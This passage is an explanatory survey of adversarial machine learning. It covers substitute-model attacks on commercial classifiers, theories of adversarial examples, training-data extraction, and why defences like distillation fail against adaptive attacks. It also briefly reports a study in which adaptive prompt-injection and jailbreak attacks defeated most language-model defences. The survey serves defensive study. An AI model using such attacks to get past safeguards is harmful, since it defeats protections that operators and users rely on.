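The refined method extends only some of the images in later rounds and periodically reverses the step's direction. It used less than a third of the queries, yet came close to the full method's results and once beat them. An outsider could plausibly send 2,000 queries to a commercial service, so this study gives a practical value for the "enough information and time" in Chio's claim.

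Chio cited an early version of the study in the abstract of *Machine Duping* (2016), a later version of his DEF CON talk. He used it to support the statement that an attacker with "a good understanding of the system" can dupe most deep learning systems, but the attackers in the study knew little more than that the target classified digits.

However, the targets were much easier to attack than "most deep learning systems". Papernot and colleagues had created all three themselves by uploading MNIST to each company's automatic training service. Amazon's model was a logistic regression that misread about 8% of digits before the attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) stresses the difference between the Google service in this study, which customers train on their own data, and Cloud Vision, a finished product that Google trained on large amounts of its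 own data.

The attackers could also alter every pixel, and any wrong digit counted as a success. They used an ε of 0.3, almost a third of the full range from black to white. People can still read such digits but would probably notice something odd. Against another target that the researchers trained on their own computer, raising ε from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the success rate from 22% to 85%. An attacker who had to keep the changes small would have succeeded much less often than the headline figures suggest.

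Guessing the target's architecture correctly helped an attacker somewhat, although Papernot and colleagues say that the choice of architecture made little difference. At an ε of 0.4, a substitute with the same architecture as the target fooled it 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 66% for the other architectures. The gap narrowed when the researchers allowed larger changes.

### Deep-pwning and the book's example

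Chio modelled Deep-pwning, his testing tool, on Metasploit, a toolkit that packages known attacks on software so that security testers can run them easily. The README in *Metasploit for Machine Learning* describes Deep-pwning as nowhere near mature or complete, and invites users to extend it until it becomes a standard testing toolkit. Ecosyste.ms' *deep-pwning*, a catalogue entry for the code, dates its creation to June 2016 and its last update to March 2023. The tool has had some use as teaching material, and Tsukerman (2019), in *Deep-pwning*, presents it in a section of a practical book on machine learning for cybersecurity. Failing such a test shows that a model has a real weakness, but passing is much weaker evidence that the model is secure, because the next attacker may use a method that the toolkit lacks.

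Chio promised live attacks in his talks that year. The DeepSec abstract lists image recognition, speech recognition and phishing detection as targets, while the conference's announcement, *Machine Duping* (2016), mentions image recognition and a captcha solver. According to O'Reilly's table of contents for their book, Chio and Freeman demonstrate both evasion and poisoning on a binary classifier.

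### Do models learn anything at all?

In his slides, Chio explains adversarial examples by saying that models do not learn concepts as people do, and then asks whether they learn anything at all. Goodfellow and colleagues had expressed a similar doubt, comparing classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing front, because they work on ordinary data but fail when tested beyond it.

Chio and Freeman's book, as summarised in SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 2* (2022), attributes adversarial examples to incomplete training data. No training set can cover every possible input, so the model learns imperfectly and attackers look for the gaps. On this view, better data might reduce these errors.

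Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples come from patterns that really do predict the right answer. For example, a texture too faint for people to notice might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A classifier trained only for accuracy would tend to use that texture, and an attacker could change it without anyone noticing.

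They define this precisely for two classes, with the label *y* equal to 1 or −1. A feature *f*, scaled to average zero, is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each input. The texture would be useful but not robust.

To test the idea, they chose a random label for each photograph in a set. They altered each photograph slightly so that a standard model would give it the chosen label, then filed it under that label. A photograph labeled "cat" might still look like a dog, and nearly all the labels would seem wrong to a person. They trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

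The new model got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first model, the new one should have done no better than chance, or about 10%.

The alterations may also have added a little of what people see in a cat. In a reply to the paper, Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which, for example, every dog became a "cat" and every cat a "ship". The visible features then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so leakage can't easily explain why the new model still got 43.7% right.

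This also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on similar data will probably learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the strictly mislabelled data. The architectures that learned more from it were also more vulnerable to examples made for the original model.

Some adversarial examples still look like plain errors. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer between models, and a new model trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have several causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) grants that their account explains transfer well but disputes that the features are real.

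People can sometimes see the patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels for adversarial images at rates well above chance. The gap between human and machine perception may be narrower than Chio's explanation implies, at least for the two kinds of image in those experiments.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a newer explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and say that the field still hasn't agreed on one. They suggest that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can activate many overlapping features a little, and the effects add up much as they do in the linear example.

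In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a model easier to attack, and that training a model to resist attacks reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and training it to resist attacks made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. But the weak features were 30 times fainter than the strong ones, so an attacker could easily overwhelm them. Real non-robust features may not be so clearly separated from robust ones.

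The mislabelled photographs show that models do learn something, which settles Chio's second question. A model trained on nothing meaningful could not recognise ordinary photographs. His first point mostly holds, since models rely partly on patterns that people don't use. This makes the problem harder for defenders than the book's explanation suggests. More data of the same kind would fill gaps, but it would also contain the same faint patterns, and a model trained for accuracy would keep using them.

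### Recovering the training data

Chio also mentions attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's outputs. For example, a company's face recogniser might give a confidence score for whether a picture shows a particular employee. An attacker can start with a blank image and keep adjusting it to raise that score. This resembles the evasion attacks above, except that the attacker lowers the model's error for a chosen name instead of raising it for the correct one.

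If every training photograph under that name shows the same person, the result may resemble that person. For a broad label such as "dog", the attacker would get at most a blurred mixture that exposes nobody. Confidence scores make the search easier because they show whether each small adjustment helped, while a label alone usually stays the same.

By 2025 and 2026, the concern had extended to large language models, which sometimes memorise passages of their training text and repeat them word for word. An attacker then only needs to find a prompt that draws the passage out, without reconstructing anything. Text that appears many times in the training data is generally at greater risk than text that appears once. But without a copy of the original, the attacker may not be able to tell a memorised phone number from one the model has made up.

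## How well defences hold, and what real attackers do

In his August 2016 slides, Chio listed distillation and adversarial training as two ways to harden a neural network against adversarial examples. Researchers published a way around distillation the same month. Adversarial training still works, within limits.

### Distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained two networks of the same size, one after the other. They trained the first on ordinary labels, such as "7" for a picture of a seven, and the second on the probabilities the first one produced, such as 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". They hoped these softer labels would leave the second network with fewer blind spots. Chio's slide describes the link between the networks differently. In the published method, both networks train on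 the same images, and the second takes only its labels from the first.

A classifier gives each label *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ and then converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation adds a constant *T*, called the temperature, to this last step:

probability of label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If two labels score 8 and 4, their probabilities are 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 73% and 27% at a temperature of 4. Both networks train at a high temperature, such as 100, and the second then runs at a temperature of 1.

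On one network, defensive distillation cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to under 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the method also worked against the one-step gradient attack. A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defeated it with three new attacks that succeeded on every image tested.

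They also worked out why the older attacks had failed. To give two labels probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 100, the second network needs raw scores that differ by about 139. At a temperature of 1, that difference gives the less likely label a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, almost as close to the original image as before.

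Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working from the network's raw scores. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut an older attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%, but temperature had no visible effect on how much one of their own attacks had to change an image. They could also craft examples that an ordinary network got wrong with high confidence, then use them against the distilled network. At the highest confidence setting they tried, all of these examples fooled the distilled network too.

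### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work builds on:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model's loss *L* as large as possible. The set *S* contains the changes the attacker may make, such as those that shift each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The outer part is the defender's problem. The defender chooses the model's parameters θ so that the average loss is small even when the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each image.

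Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by starting from a random point in *S*, taking a small gradient step, moving any pixel that had left the permitted range back into it, and repeating. They restarted this search up to 100,000 times on single images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. This suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but it doesn't rule out a worse change.

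When large changes to the images were allowed, a network trained against the faster one-step attack learned to handle that attack's particular examples but had no resistance to the stronger, repeated version. Networks also had to be large enough, because small ones trained against the stronger attack assigned every image to the same class.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, and under the strongest attack tested the adversarially trained model got 45.8% right. It did far better against attackers who couldn't see inside it, scoring about 86% on examples prepared with an ordinarily trained copy of the network and 64.2% on examples prepared with a separate, adversarially trained copy. The substitute attacks that worked so well on Amazon's and Google's services would therefore probably have had much less success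 against a model like this.

Training the CIFAR-10 model took roughly eight times as long as usual, because every batch of images went through seven attack steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

Hardened models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers under a standard set of attacks. As of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the 8-level category got 75.28% of images right under attack and 93.6% without one. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% right without an attack. Some of that gap comes from comparing different designs, but hardened models in this category still scored 7.6 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

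The rise from 45.8% to 75.28% in nine years is real progress, but the best model still gets a quarter of the images wrong on a small, easy benchmark when the attacker may make only faint changes. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Bunzel reports an average accuracy of 46.69% under attack, with the attacker allowed half as much change.

More computing power alone may not bring defences up to human performance. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching people on CIFAR-10 with the techniques of the time would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. People scored only about 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer matched its label. A defence that scores 75% is therefore about 15 points below a realistic maximum, rather than 25.

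The hardest limit for a security engineer is that a model is trained to resist only the changes in the set *S*. Training against small changes to every pixel doesn't specifically prepare it for large changes to a few. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested hardened CIFAR-10 models against an attacker who could alter 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels by any amount. One model, trained against changes of limited total size, fell below 10% accuracy, while a model trained against this kind of attack kept about a third. *Auto-ART* (2026) tried several kinds of change on ten models and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. Real attackers aren't limited to *S*, and for malware or email it isn't even clear how to define *S*.

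### What a certificate proves

Every score so far comes from attacking a model and counting the failures. As Carlini and Wagner point out, this can only give an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack might find more failures. A certified defence gives a lower bound by proving that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

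For a linear model, the proof is simple. In the earlier example of a spam filter with 1,000 features, the spammer could lower a message's score by at most 5. If the filter blocks anything above 0, it will certainly block a message that starts at 8.

Neural networks need more elaborate methods. One is randomised smoothing, which eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Evasion Attack*, a textbook chapter, lists with adversarial training and formal verification as the three classes of defence that have proved resilient. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share *p* of the votes, no change smaller than

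*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 90%, *R* is 0.64. A small colour photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly could move each value by about 0.012, or 3 brightness levels out of 255, without any effect.

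The guarantee covers only the stability of the model's answer, so a wrong answer can be certified, as can an answer from a poisoned model. The proof applies only to changes of the stated kind and size, which leaves out a sticker on a road sign or a rewritten email. The program estimates *p* from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the engineer sets in advance. The noise makes images harder to classify, so guaranteeing stability against larger changes usually reduces accuracy.

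### Attacks designed for the defence

Distillation had passed its tests because the attackers in those tests did not tailor their attacks to it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and many published defences failed when first tested against one.

*Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?*, a set of slides, lists many defences from around 2018, including resizing the image, smoothing it with a median filter and compressing it. Some of these defences interfere with the gradient, as distillation did. In the university lecture *Defenses against Evasion Attacks*, Vakanski (2024) sorts such defences into three groups: those that make the gradient vanish or explode, those that add a step with no usable gradient, and those that make random choices so that the gradient differs each time. In each case, an attack that follows the gradient fails, although the model is as easy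 to fool as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their adaptive attacks fully defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. Adversarial training was among the few defences that held up.

After that, researchers who proposed defences began to test them with their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen such defences they examined. They had picked the thirteen for their teaching value, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that inventors are poor judges of their own defences. Someone who has spent a year building a defence has little reason to spend another breaking it, and may lack the skills.

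Automated checks can catch part of the problem. *Auto-ART* includes a test for hidden gradients that flagged 11 of 12 setups known to have them. RobustBench supplements its standard evaluations with better attacks and adaptive evaluations submitted by outsiders, so its scores can fall after publication.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make models ignore their safety training. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

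Rando and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (February 2025) that this newer work addresses a less clearly defined problem than the work on images. With images, researchers can agree on what counts as a permitted change and a wrong answer. A chatbot's attacker can type anything, and people disagree about which replies are harmful. A decade of work on the better-defined problem produced 75% on small photographs, so there isn't much reason to expect quick success on the vaguer one.

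### What attackers do in practice

At the start of their chapter on the O'Reilly site, Chio and Freeman mention published attacks on antivirus engines, spam filters, intrusion detectors and sentiment analysis programs, but say these attacks had "rarely been observed in the wild".

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of the field, describes a years-long contest between spammers and the people who build spam filters. Spammers misspelled words that filters associate with spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the message inside an image, where text filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images and with fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much as websites do in captchas to block spammers' bots. Defenders next used filters that learned from the look of the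 image, and image spam declined.

This is evasion of learned models for profit, on an enormous scale. So the book's statement holds only for evasion in which the attacker calculates the change with gradients or a substitute model. Even there the evidence is mixed. In December 2018, an IBM speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems* (2019) said it was common for attackers to use AI to craft emails that avoid companies' spam filters. The published summary gives no figures for this trend.

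*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022), co-written by David Freeman, Chio's co-author on the book, argues from industry case studies that attackers mostly use simple tactics to defeat machine learning systems. It argues that this is why security teams have given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The paper recommends that researchers describe attackers by economic factors, such as what an attack costs to prepare and what it earns.

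Simple tactics make sense for criminals, since a spammer can misspell a word without using a model, queries or mathematics. Calculated attacks become worthwhile only once a defence stops simple ones, so their rarity is as much evidence that most defences are weak as that the models are safe. Some calculated attacks probably also go unnoticed, because a successful evasion is one the detector didn't flag. An analyst who later finds the missed file can't easily tell whether its author used a gradient or got lucky.

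Researchers have produced the most spectacular demonstrations. In 2019, the Chinese company Tencent showed that it could make a Tesla veer while driving itself by attacking its machine learning, according to *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A basic attack doesn't require a large company. CSET made an image classifier label a university building a triceratops with 99.9% confidence, using under 20 lines of code that ran in about a second. But CSET had an exact copy of the classifier, which an outside attacker often lacks.

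### Slowing attackers down, or limiting the damage

Where a model can't be made safe, Chio's fallback was to slow attackers down. How much this helps depends on whether it slows every attack or only the first. The substitute attack on Amazon's and Google's services took as few as 800 queries. If a service allowed each account 100 queries a day, an attacker would need eight accounts for a day or one account for eight days. That is inconvenient and gives the operator a chance to notice. Once attackers have built the substitute, though, they can produce as many adversarial examples as they like without another query. Retraining the target may not help much either, since such examples often fool separately trained models too.

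Lohn accepts that defences can raise an attacker's costs in narrow cases, but thinks the economics favour the attacker because retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack. Limits on queries also hurt a company that earns money from each query. Slowing attackers down works best against people who have easier targets elsewhere, as most criminals do, and works badly against a government that wants to fool one particular system.

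He mainly recommends assuming that attackers will fool some of the models and designing the whole system so that this doesn't lead to disaster. Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign so that a car's camera reads it as a 45 mph speed limit. The car could still stop if its radar detects crossing traffic, its map marks an intersection or other cars are stopping. If the sticker fools the camera nine times in ten and the radar independently misses crossing traffic once in fifty, the camera and radar fail together less than 2% of the time, a greater improvement than any image classifier on the RobustBench list offers.

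That calculation depends heavily on independence. A second camera with a second image model would add much less than the radar, because the sticker might well fool both models. The extra evidence has to come from something the attacker can't easily change, such as the sender's history for email. Lohn also warns that attackers can look for a single point of failure or compromise several parts at once. Human review helps where decisions are few and slow, like large payments, but nobody can check every message that a spam filter lets through.

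Chio and Freeman's book is compatible with this view. According to O'Reilly's table of contents, chapter 7 lists robustness to attackers as one feature of a production system, and also covers monitoring, alerts and "graceful degradation", where a system keeps working in a reduced form when part of it fails. Chapter 8 covers defences for the model itself.

Biggio and Roli recommend that designers simulate attacks before release and plot a model's accuracy against the strength of the attack. A model that starts out more accurate than another may lose accuracy much faster as the attack gets stronger. Chio wanted engineers to measure "malleability", and this curve is a workable way to do so. Unlike a single accuracy figure, it also shows the designer of the wider system how strong an attack the model can withstand before the system has to rely on its other safeguards.
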